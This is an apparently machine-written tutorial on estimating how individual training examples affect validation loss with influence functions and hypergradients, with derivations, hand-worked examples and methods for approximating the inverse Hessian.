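# Finding training examples that raise validation loss with influence functions and hypergradients

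## Training examples, validation loss and the question of what to remove

An influence function estimates how a trained model's loss on held-out data would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight in training. A hypergradient, the gradient of that loss with respect to settings such as the weights on the training examples, gives the same kind of estimate. Developers use both to find training examples that make a model worse, usually to inspect, relabel or delete them. Neither method requires retraining the model for each example.

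In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a classifier on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Before training, they changed 20% of the positive labels to negative as a test. A developer who didn't know about the changed labels would want to find the scans that were making the classifier worse, but having a radiologist reread them all would be impractical. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore scored each training scan by how much it raised the loss on the test scans that the classifier got wrong. Mislabelled scans tended to score higher than the rest.

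They also ran the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 4s from 9s, with 20% of the 9s relabelled as 4s. One cut-off on the score flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.40% of the rest, or roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones. But an example can raise the loss even when its label is correct. When Jørgensen and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with its original labels, it mistook one 4 for a 2. Six of the ten most influential training images for that mistake were harmful, and all six were 2s that looked like the misread 4.

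### Loss, gradient and curvature

A classifier of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. These are its parameters, written together as θ, and the X-ray network has 11 million of them. For an example z, the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on z. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. The training loss is the average over the n training examples:

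R(θ) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Training searches for parameters θ that make R small. The gradient of R gives, for each parameter, the rate at which R rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes this gradient and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. At a minimum, the gradient of R is zero. The gradients of the individual examples are mostly nonzero there, but they cancel. When an example with a nonzero gradient is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so the minimum moves.

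How far the minimum moves when a training example is removed depends on the curvature of the training loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, describes this curvature. If the example's gradient is equally large in two directions, removing the example shifts the minimum further in the direction where the loss curves less. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this effect of curvature as the resistance of the other training points to the removal. A model with p parameters has a p × p Hessian, which for 11 million parameters means about 121 trillion entries, and much of the research on influence functions is about how to avoid building it.

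### Training, validation and test sets

The developer needs three separate sets of data. The training set determines the parameters. The validation set is a group of held-out examples. The developer uses their average loss, called the validation loss, to score the training examples. The developer uses the test set only for a final check.

Training examples should be scored by validation loss, even though using training loss would avoid having to set data aside. *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient* (Pedregosa, 2016) explains why this is true for hyperparameters, the settings that ordinary training leaves fixed, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Choosing the penalty strength that minimises training loss always results in no penalty. Similarly, a developer who chose example weights to minimise the weighted training loss would shift weight onto the examples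 the model already fits.

The third set is needed because validation loss is no longer an independent measurement once it has guided the choice of deletions. Larsen, Hansen and colleagues (1996), in *Design and regularization of neural networks*, tuned penalties by following the gradient of validation error, and warned of "overusing the validation set", especially with a separate penalty for every parameter. Data cleaning carries the same risk or a greater one, because it has a separate adjustable weight for every training example. In one experiment, Larsen and colleagues kept 8,500 independent examples for the final test. Jørgensen and colleagues instead computed their scores on test images. That does no harm when the aim is to count flipped labels, but anyone who then deleted the flagged scans and retrained would need fresh data to judge the result.

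### Weights, removal and the sign of a score

An example's weight is the number that multiplies its loss in training, normally 1/n. Upweighting an example by a small amount ε makes its weight 1/n + ε, and removing it makes its weight 0, which is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Because removal is a change in weight, we can use calculus to estimate its effect from that of a tiny change.

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's effect directly, by training again without the example and measuring the change in loss. Scoring all n examples this way takes n training runs. If each run took an hour, scoring the 60,000 training images of MNIST would take almost seven years on one machine. To compare their estimates with retraining results for a small image network, Koh and Liang cut MNIST to a tenth of its size and the network to 2,616 parameters. They still retrained for only 100 examples,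 each time continuing from the existing parameters. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes leave-one-out retraining as computationally prohibitive even for small models, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls it infeasible for large language models.

Besides taking a lot of compute, leave-one-out retraining can give unreliable results. Removing one example out of 60,000 usually changes the loss very little, and changing only the random seed may change it more, so measuring one example's effect reliably can take several runs. Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity among the reasons researchers increasingly question whether influence functions should even aim to match leave-one-out retraining.

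The influence score avoids the retraining. It is the derivative of validation loss with respect to ε, the extra weight on the example, at ε = 0. A positive score means extra weight raises validation loss, so the example is harmful, and a negative score means it is helpful. Removing the example changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted removal effect is minus the influence score divided by n. If this effect is negative, deleting the example should lower validation loss.

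A one-parameter model illustrates the arithmetic. Let θ be an estimate of some quantity, and let the loss on a measurement x be ½(θ − x)². The training measurements are 1, 2, 3 and 10, so the training loss is lowest at their mean, θ = 4. The validation set holds one measurement, 2, so the validation loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2. Adding weight ε to the 10 raises θ at an initial rate of 6 per unit of ε, and validation loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit of θ, so the influence score of the 10 is 6 × 2 = 12.

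| Training measurement | Its own training loss | Influence score | Predicted removal effect | Actual removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −6 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −4 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 18.0 | +12 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The estimates have the right signs and ranking, but their sizes are off because a derivative is accurate only for small changes, and removing one of four examples is a large one. With thousands of examples, the step of 1/n would be much smaller, and in a model this simple the error would nearly vanish.

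Papers use inconsistent signs for influence scores. Koh and Liang define the score as above, but some of their plots show its negative, which puts helpful examples at the top. Sindlinger and colleagues leave the minus sign out of the formula, so their high scores mark helpful examples. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, define a positive score as marking a harmful example, but later call the supporting images in their examples positively influential. From here on, a positive score always means a harmful example, whatever sign the original paper uses. Many papers also score against one test example at a time. Averaging those scores over a validation set gives the influence score for validation loss, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives.

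### Harmful, mislabelled, unusual and high-loss examples

A harmful example is a training example whose presence raises validation loss, whether or not its label is correct. In the table above, the 10 has a score of 12 whether it is a typing error or an accurate measurement. Whether an example is harmful does depend on the validation set. If the validation measurement had been 8, all four signs would flip and the 10 would be the only helpful example, even though its own training loss, the highest of the four, would be the same.

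Koh and Liang show that correctly labelled training examples can be harmful. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted, and Koh and Liang removed 20 who had not. With three of the four remaining children readmitted, the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, those four training records had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient, and the records of the three readmitted children were the harmful ones. The errors came from the absence of the 20 removed children, and deleting the three harmful records would have left only one child in the training data.

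Wrong labels can also do little damage. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) compares training on clean and noisy labels across tasks of different difficulty, and reports that label noise reduces test accuracy less when the task is hard. It suggests that this is because the classes in a hard task already overlap, so swapping some labels changes the data less. This finding is about whole datasets, so it does not show that any particular mislabelled example is harmless.

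High loss is the warning sign that takes the least compute to find, but it misses some harmful examples and flags some useful ones. *Late Stopping* (2023), which presents a method for discarding the examples that a network learns last, reports that some images have a lower training loss after mislabelling than before, because they resemble the common members of the wrong class. The method also discards some correctly labelled images from rare subclasses. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied language models that learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They ranked each pair by its loss under a model trained on the other half of the data. (They call this "validation loss", but it is the loss of a candidate training example.) Training on the hardest pairs, those with the highest loss, made the models worse. Flipping the labels of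 the hardest 40% did not fix this, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. The pairs between those two cutoffs seem to have hurt the small model and helped the large one.

Whether a training example is harmful can depend on the choice of loss. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a larger proportion of hard examples in training raised accuracy on ordinary test images but lowered it on images altered to fool the classifier. A developer has to decide which of the two accuracies matters before using any score to classify those examples as harmful.

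Some well-known demonstrations of influence functions measure self-influence, the effect of an example's weight on its own loss. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails for a spam filter, then ranked the emails by self-influence. Checking emails in that order found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked MNIST images with their original labels in the same way and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Self-influence needs no validation set and is a sensible way to order examples for human inspection. But it cannot separate harmful examples from helpful ones, because at a proper minimum, extra weight on an example can never raise that example's own loss, so self-influence has the same sign for every example.

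### Origins of the two methods

Influence functions come from statistics, where Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife, from a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, replaced repeated refitting with a derivative. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, present it in terms of example weights, with 1 for a data point kept and 0 for one left out. Hampel (1974) studied the first derivative of an estimator as a way to judge its robustness, and Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, gave a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression. According to Cook (2011), in *Cook's Distance*, few people before 1975 realised that a single observation could reverse the conclusion of an analysis. By the 1990s, neural network researchers also needed to avoid the computation of repeated refitting, and *Linear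 unlearning for cross-validation* proposed a linear approximation to leaving out one example at a time. In 2017, Koh and Liang worked out how to apply influence functions to modern networks, after decades in which statisticians had mostly tried them on small datasets (one classic study had 24 data points). Hypergradients come from separate work on tuning hyperparameters, which Pedregosa traces to Larsen and colleagues in 1996 and to Bengio in 2000. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, pointed out that the training data is another set of hyperparameters, and that the same derivatives extend to its weighting. Their demonstration adjusted pixels instead of weights, using the gradient of validation loss to turn ten blank images into a training set for MNIST.

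## How influence on validation loss is defined

The influence score is a derivative, so it has an explicit formula. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the calculation as two successive approximations, first of the change in the parameters and then of the change in the loss. Separating them is useful because their errors have different causes.

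### Deriving the formula

Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, which minimise the training loss R(θ), and let V(θ) be the validation loss. If one training example z gets extra weight ε, training minimises a slightly different function:

R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Call its minimum θ(ε), so that θ(0) = θ̂. Now suppose that training really does reach the minimum in both cases. The gradient, written ∇, is zero at a minimum, which gives two equations:

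∇R(θ̂) = 0

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The lower equation determines θ(ε), but only implicitly. To get at it, write Δ for the parameter change θ(ε) − θ̂ and expand the equation to first order around θ̂. This step needs a loss that is twice differentiable, because the expansion contains second derivatives. With H for the Hessian of R at θ̂, the result is:

∇R(θ̂) + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε · ∇²L(z, θ̂)] · Δ ≈ 0

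The leading term is zero because θ̂ is a minimum. The term ε · ∇²L(z, θ̂) · Δ is negligible because Δ is roughly proportional to ε, so the product is on the order of ε². That leaves H · Δ ≈ −ε · ∇L(z, θ̂).

Solving for Δ requires the inverse of H. The inverse exists if H is positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upwards in every direction from θ̂. Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the rate at which the parameters move:

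dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

By the chain rule, the validation loss changes at the rate of its own gradient times this movement:

**influence score of z = −∇V(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)**

The ᵀ means the vectors on either side of H⁻¹ combine into a single number. Removing an example sets ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss is the same expression without the minus sign, divided by n.

Koh and Liang derive the parameter change in this way and acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, because it assumes that the minimum moves smoothly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) justifies this assumption with the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which an equation defines one quantity as a smooth function of another. The paper requires the objective to have continuous second derivatives and to be strongly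 convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies the theorem under the weaker condition that the Hessian is invertible at θ̂. If the Hessian is also positive definite, θ̂ is guaranteed to be a minimum and not a saddle point.

### Where the assumptions fail

Neural networks usually violate these conditions. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The consequences depend on which condition fails.

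If training stops short of the minimum, the gradient g is not zero. Koh and Liang considered a Newton step from that point, which jumps to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. When a training example gets extra weight ε, the step is, to first order, −H⁻¹g plus ε times the usual derivative. The term −H⁻¹g is the same whichever example gets the extra weight, so it doesn't affect comparisons between examples, at least near a minimum.

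Missing second derivatives can cause larger errors. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The hinge loss it used is a flat line and a sloping line that meet at a kink. The second derivative is zero on both lines, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the kink. The scores considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. When Koh and Liang kept the trained model but computed the scores with a smooth curve in place of the kink, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose to 0.95 for the 100 most influential examples.

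If the Hessian H is not positive definite, it may have no inverse, or its inverse may move the parameters in a direction that increases the training loss. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal of H. Bae and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalising the retrained parameters for moving away from θ̂, so a damped score estimates a slightly different quantity from the original one.

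*Concept Influence* notes that influence functions typically rely on a unique global minimum, but a network has many minima. The formula follows the one that training found, while retraining from a new random start may reach another. Experiments on networks are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

### What each factor contributes

The validation gradient ∇V(θ̂) points in the direction in parameter space where validation loss rises fastest. It is the same for every training example, so scores differ only because of the other two factors.

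Giving a training example z more weight moves the parameters against its gradient ∇L(z, θ̂), which improves the fit to z. Ignoring curvature, this also lowers validation loss if the example's gradient points the same way as the validation gradient, and the example is then called helpful. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, validation loss rises and the example is harmful. The length of the example's gradient matters too, because an example that the model already fits well has a short gradient and barely moves the parameters.

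The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions where the training loss has low curvature, because the rest of the data constrains the parameters less there. This can even reverse a score's sign. For example, a model might have two parameters, with training-loss curvature 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. If the validation gradient is (1, 0.1) and the example's gradient is (1, −0.2), the score without the Hessian is −(1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = −0.98, so the example looks helpful. The inverse Hessian divides each product by the curvature in its direction, so the score becomes −(1/1 − 0.02/0.01) = +1, and the example is harmful. The sign changes because the gradients' slight disagreement is along the second parameter, which the other data barely constrains.

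Koh and Liang show the same effect on real data, using logistic regression to separate the 1s and 7s of MNIST. Write x for an image's pixels and y for its label, +1 or −1. The model gives label y the probability σ(yθᵀx), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. For a test image x′ with label y′, the influence score works out as:

−y′y · σ(−y′θᵀx′) · σ(−yθᵀx) · x′ᵀH⁻¹x

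Each σ factor is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The factor is 0.01 for a training image that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, and close to 1 for an image that it confidently misclassifies. When Koh and Liang dropped the training image's factor from the formula, many images that should have had scores near zero appeared influential.

Without the Hessian, the last factor becomes x′ᵀx, the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two images. Pixel values are never negative, so neither is this sum, and the sign of the score depends only on whether the labels match. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 therefore appears helpful and every 1 appears harmful. With the full formula, many of the harmful training images are 7s. Koh and Liang show one that the model treats as very different from the test image, and training on it makes the model less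 confident that the test image is a 7.

Training on one 7 can raise the loss on another because the directions along which H measures curvature are combinations of parameters. One direction might raise the weights on one pen stroke and lower those on another. Two 7s written in different styles can have gradients with opposite signs along that direction, even though they share many dark pixels. If few other images constrain that direction, it has a large effect on the influence score. The weights on the shared pixels have less effect because thousands of images constrain them.

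*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence scores with and without the Hessian estimate different things. The plain product of gradients predicts the effect of one more training step on the example, whereas the product with the inverse Hessian predicts where training would settle if the example permanently had more weight. Li and colleagues compared the two on logistic regression for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The model has a single minimum, so they could compute the Hessian accurately. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. To predict the effect of deleting an example and retraining, a developer needs the version with the Hessian, or a good substitute for it.

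Large gradients also cause a practical problem, since a few outliers can dominate a ranking. Results from Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that large gradients can help find mislabelled examples but can also have other causes. For one misclassified test digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels. For one misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, and some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts. Sindlinger and colleagues limit the effect of outliers by correcting the gradients for curvature and then rescaling them to unit length. This may give a better ranking for some purposes, but the result is no longer the derivative of the loss, so dividing it by n does not predict the effect of removing an example.

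### A worked example with four values

The training measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the earlier example are enough to go through the whole calculation by hand. The loss on a measurement z is again ½(θ − z)², and training again gives the mean, θ̂ = 4. This time the validation set has two values, 2 and 3, so the validation loss is:

V(θ) = ½ · [½(θ − 2)² + ½(θ − 3)²]

At θ = 4, the validation loss is ½ · (2 + 0.5) = 1.25, and its gradient is the average of 4 − 2 and 4 − 3, which is 1.5. Every training example's loss has second derivative 1, so H and its inverse are both 1. The gradient of the loss on a training example z is 4 − z.

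For the value 10, the example's gradient is 4 − 10 = −6. Its influence score is −1.5 × 1 × (−6) = +9, so the example is harmful, and the predicted effect of removing it is −9/4 = −2.25. Without the 10, the mean of the training values is 2 and the validation loss is ½ · (0 + 0.5) = 0.25, so the actual change is −1.00.

| Value removed | Own gradient | Influence score | Predicted new θ | Actual new θ | Predicted removal effect | Actual removal effect |
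|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −4.5 | 4.75 | 5.00 | +1.125 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | −3.0 | 4.50 | 4.67 | +0.75 | +1.22 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 4.25 | 4.33 | +0.375 | +0.56 |
| 10 | −6 | +9.0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | −2.25 | −1.00 |

As before, the formula gives the right signs and ranking but the wrong sizes. It underestimates the damage from removing 1, 2 or 3, and its estimate of the benefit from removing 10 is more than twice the actual benefit.

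### Why the sizes are wrong

Part of the error comes from the predicted shift in θ, which is always three quarters of the actual shift. The formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, which includes curvature from the example being removed. After the removal, only three of the four values contribute curvature, so θ moves 4/3 as far as predicted.

For linear regression, this correction has an exact form. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the true parameter change equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example determines the model's prediction for its own inputs. For a mean of n values, every leverage is 1/n, so the true change is 4/3 times the estimate when n = 4 and 1.0001 times the estimate when n = 10,000. The textbook *Linear Model and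 Extensions* (2024) uses leverages to compute all the leave-one-out coefficients from a single fit, so this error is avoidable in linear regression.

The formula ranks the four values correctly because they have equal leverage. When leverages differ, the ranking can be wrong even in linear regression. Hu and colleagues give an example in which one point has the largest estimated influence, but removing the point with the highest leverage changes the prediction more. Outliers often have high leverage, so the formula may underestimate the influence of the examples a developer is looking for.

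According to *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), leave-one-out diagnostics converge to influence functions as the number of training examples, n, grows. How large n must be depends on the size of the model. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average is that number divided by n. A thousand examples are therefore plenty for estimating a mean but far too few for a model with 900 parameters.

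In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested this with logistic regression on images, text and audio, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. The ordinary formula typically underestimated the effects. They corrected it by using, for each example, the Hessian without that example, which in logistic regression again means dividing by 1 − h. The corrected predictions were close to the results of refitting. On a set of film reviews with 512 features each, the two formulas agreed when reviews far outnumbered features, but the ordinary one became less accurate as the number of reviews was reduced. They also added mislabelled test images to the training data, including a car labelled as a truck. The ordinary formula underestimated how much removing such an image would change the model's prediction for it.

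The rest of the error in the four-value example comes from treating the validation loss as linear in θ. If θ moves from 4 by an amount Δ, the validation loss changes by exactly 1.5Δ + ½Δ². The influence score keeps the 1.5Δ and ignores the ½Δ², which is positive whichever way θ moves. Removing the 10 gives Δ = −2, so the true change is −3 + 2 = −1. Correcting only the parameter shift would make the prediction worse, moving it from −2.25 to −3, because the two errors partly cancel. For the values 1, 2 and 3, both errors make the score underestimate the change in validation loss.

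Here, the ignored term accounts for overshoot. Removing the 10 moves θ to 2, past 2.5, where validation loss is lowest. This overshoot will matter to anyone who deletes more examples.

Ye and colleagues think this neglected curvature is a major reason influence functions fail on neural networks trained with noisy labels. They tracked a network during training on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that human annotators labelled, often wrongly. The scores got better at picking out mislabelled images when the network's validation accuracy rose and worse when it fell, whether or not the method used the Hessian to estimate the parameter change. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because more than the curvature of the validation loss changes when a network starts to memorise wrong labels.

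Errors of this kind can affect the ranking of influence scores as well as their size. In the FashionMNIST experiment, Li and colleagues compared influence scores with the measured effect of increasing an example's weight and training to the new minimum. The larger the increase, the less the rankings agreed. They also found that removing examples and upweighting them by a finite amount can produce different rankings even when both effects are calculated exactly, in which case a derivative at ε = 0 can't match both.

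### From single validation examples to the whole set

The score for a validation set is the average of the scores for its members. In the four-value example, the 10 scores +12 against the validation value 2 and +6 against the value 3, so its score for the set is +9. *HyperINF* (2024) uses an equivalent formula that replaces the single validation gradient with the mean gradient over the set. Averaging the gradients first reduces computation, because the developer multiplies by the inverse Hessian once for the entire validation set, and each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product.

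Averaging also discards information. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, name two ways this happens: compensation, where opposing effects cancel, and dominance, where a few large scores outweigh the rest. Both are easy to produce with the same four training values.

To illustrate compensation, suppose the validation values are 2 and 6. Their gradients at θ = 4 are +2 and −2, so the average gradient is zero and all four training examples get a score of zero, even though the training example 10 scores +12 against one validation value and −12 against the other. Removing an example with a score of zero can still do harm. Deleting the 10 would raise the validation loss from 2 to 4, because θ = 4 was already the best value for this validation set.

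A single validation example can dominate the average. Suppose the validation values are 5, 5, 5 and 0. The training example with value 10 has a score of −6 against each 5 and +24 against the 0, for an average of +1.5, so it counts as harmful even though it lowers the loss on three of the four validation examples. If the 0 is a recording error, a developer who removes the 10 will be changing the training set to fit a mistake in the validation set.

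Vitel and Chhabra tried replacing the average with ranks. Their method ranks all the training examples separately for each validation example and adds up the ranks, so that no single validation example can dominate by having large scores. Another version gives votes to the training examples that look worst for each validation example. Both versions ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong. When Vitel and Chhabra filtered noisy training data for language models, these methods often led to better test accuracy than averaging. But they also changed how scores are combined across the network's layers, so the gain may not come from how they treated the validation set. A sum of ranks also no longer predicts a change in loss.

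Scores keep the same units when they are computed separately for each class. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) computes a vector of scores for each training example, with one score for every class in the validation set. An example that harms every class is a natural candidate for removal, but many examples help some classes and harm others, and a single average hides this trade-off. If negative scores are helpful, one example might score −3 for cats and +1 for dogs, while another scores +1 for cats and −3 for dogs. With equally many cats and dogs in the validation set, each example averages −1 and looks mildly helpful, although it harms one class. Giving both examples more weight yields −2 for each class, so both classes improve, which neither example could achieve alone. The paper therefore adjusts the weights of all the training examples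 together instead of deciding on each one separately.

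## What the inverse Hessian costs and how it is approximated

The direct way to compute influence scores is to calculate every entry of the Hessian H and then invert it. For n training examples and p parameters, this takes O(np² + p³) operations, ignoring constant factors, according to Koh and Liang. The np² term comes from averaging the second derivatives of the n losses, and the p³ term comes from the inversion. Storing the matrix also requires space for p² numbers.

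This is impractical even for small networks. *HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) used two image classifiers, with 61,706 and 176,122 parameters. At four bytes an entry, the Hessian would take about 15 GB for the smaller network and 124 GB for the larger, which has just under three times as many parameters but needs about eight times the storage. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries and would take up four million terabytes. Inverting it would take about 10²⁷ operations, or some 30,000 years on a processor that does 10¹⁵ a second.

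### One solve for the whole validation set

The score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and the validation gradient v = ∇V(θ̂), not the inverse itself. A developer can compute this inverse-Hessian-vector product, s = H⁻¹v, once and then score each training example z as −s · ∇L(z, θ̂). The vector s has p entries, so it takes no more memory than the model.

In the earlier two-parameter example, dividing the validation gradient (1, 0.1) by the curvatures 1 and 0.01 gives s = (1, 10). The training example, with gradient (1, −0.2), again scores +1.

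Multiplying H⁻¹ by the training gradients instead would take n solves. Some uses of influence functions require repeated solves. Ranking the training data separately for each of m validation examples takes m solves, and self-influence takes one per training example, because the example's own gradient appears on both sides of H⁻¹. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, point out that an iterative solver must repeat its full computation each time.

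### Iterative solvers

Finding s means solving Hs = v. An iterative solver starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it, using H only to multiply vectors. These products can be computed without building H, because Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction u. Standard software computes Hu in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, which is O(p) for one example and O(np) for the whole training set.

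The conjugate gradient method finds s by minimising the function ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, whose gradient, Ht − v, is zero at t = s. It moves downhill in a sequence of directions chosen so that no step undoes the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it finishes after at most p steps, and Koh and Liang report that far fewer are enough for a good approximation. The method assumes that H is positive definite, since otherwise the function has no unique minimum. Its main drawback is that every step requires a pass through all n training examples. Estimating the products from small samples would be faster, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that conjugate gradient performs poorly with the resulting noise.

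Koh and Liang's alternative, LiSSA, tolerates sampling. It uses the Neumann series, the matrix version of a familiar sum. For a number a between 0 and 2, 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and the same holds for a matrix such as H if all its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions, are between 0 and 2. Multiplying the series by v gives a recursion that needs one Hessian-vector product per step:

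s₀ = v

sⱼ = v + (I − H) sⱼ₋₁

Here I is the identity matrix. LiSSA replaces H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen example or a small batch. The result is right on average but noisy, so the developer runs the recursion several times and averages the results.

For logistic regression on MNIST, Koh and Liang used 10 repeats of 5,000 steps. That is 50,000 single-example products, fewer than the 55,000 in one step of conjugate gradient on the same data. The scores still accurately predicted the results of retraining. A single repeat gave noisier scores but also identified the most influential images.

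Networks often have curvatures well above 2, so the recursion also needs a scaling factor α. With damping λ added to the diagonal, it becomes:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ − α(H + λI) sⱼ₋₁ + αv

This recursion is gradient descent on the function that conjugate gradient minimises, with damping included. Its terms also correspond to training steps, which matters for hypergradients. Wang and colleagues give the condition for convergence as α < 1/(σ + λ), where σ is the largest eigenvalue. They replace H with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, because the recursion would diverge for any α if H had an eigenvalue below −λ.

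The recursion can fail badly when α is wrong. *HyperINF* compared methods on random matrices and found that LiSSA's error often grew exponentially, but the recursion the paper describes has no scaling factor. For a matrix built from 200 random vectors with 512 entries each, random matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue at about 6.8, so the unscaled recursion has to diverge. The test is therefore little evidence of how LiSSA performs when tuned.

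Tuning is hard on deep networks, though. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) discusses earlier criticism that LiSSA fails to converge on large networks. Klochkov and Liu estimate two statistics of the Hessian by random sketching, which again needs only Hessian-vector products. Wang and colleagues found that the best α ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets and that accuracy was very sensitive to α. Even with a good α, the recursion can take thousands of steps.

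The series converges slowly in directions with low curvature. In the two-parameter example with α = 1 and no damping, the first entry of s is correct from the first term. The second approaches 10 as 10 × (1 − 0.99ᴶ), where J is the number of terms. After 50 terms it is only 3.9, and the training example's score is −0.21, so a harmful example looks helpful. The score's sign becomes correct at 69 terms, and the second entry takes about 460 terms to get within 1% of its final value.

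### How damping changes the scores

Damping makes H + λI invertible, but it also changes the ranking. Along a direction with curvature c, the undamped formula multiplies the gradients' agreement by 1/c, and the damped one multiplies it by 1/(c + λ). This hardly matters when c is much larger than λ, but it greatly reduces the contribution of directions where c is smaller. For the same two-parameter example:

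| Damping λ | s | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 10.00) | +1.00 |
| 0.001 | (1.00, 9.09) | +0.82 |
| 0.01 | (0.99, 5.00) | +0.01 |
| 0.1 | (0.91, 0.91) | −0.73 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.10) | −0.48 |

If the damping λ is much larger than the curvature in every direction, the Hessian has almost no effect and the ranking approaches that of plain gradient products. With too little damping, directions with almost no curvature dominate the scores, and small errors in estimating that curvature cause large errors in s.

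Stopping the Neumann recursion early has a similar effect to damping. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps gives approximately the same result as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. A developer who sets λ to 0.0001 and stops after 1,000 steps with α = 0.1 gets an effective damping of about 0.01.

Wang and colleagues tested whether low-curvature directions carry useful information by removing them from s in networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes after retraining without random subsets of the training data. An LDS of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. Removing the low-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially, which is evidence against heavy damping, at least for those networks.

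There is no agreed way to choose λ. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small convolutional network. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a common recommendation of a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, set separately for each layer. For their own method, Li, Le and colleagues averaged only the largest eigenvalues, which gives more damping. Their released code uses half the mean of all the eigenvalues because that was more stable. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats damping as a hyperparameter to tune. An example whose estimated influence changes sign within the plausible range of λ is a poor candidate for deletion.

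### Replacing the Hessian with a simpler matrix

The alternative to a long iterative solve is to approximate H by a matrix that is easy to invert. Most methods start with the Gauss–Newton matrix. H combines the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first. For common losses such as cross-entropy, it has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

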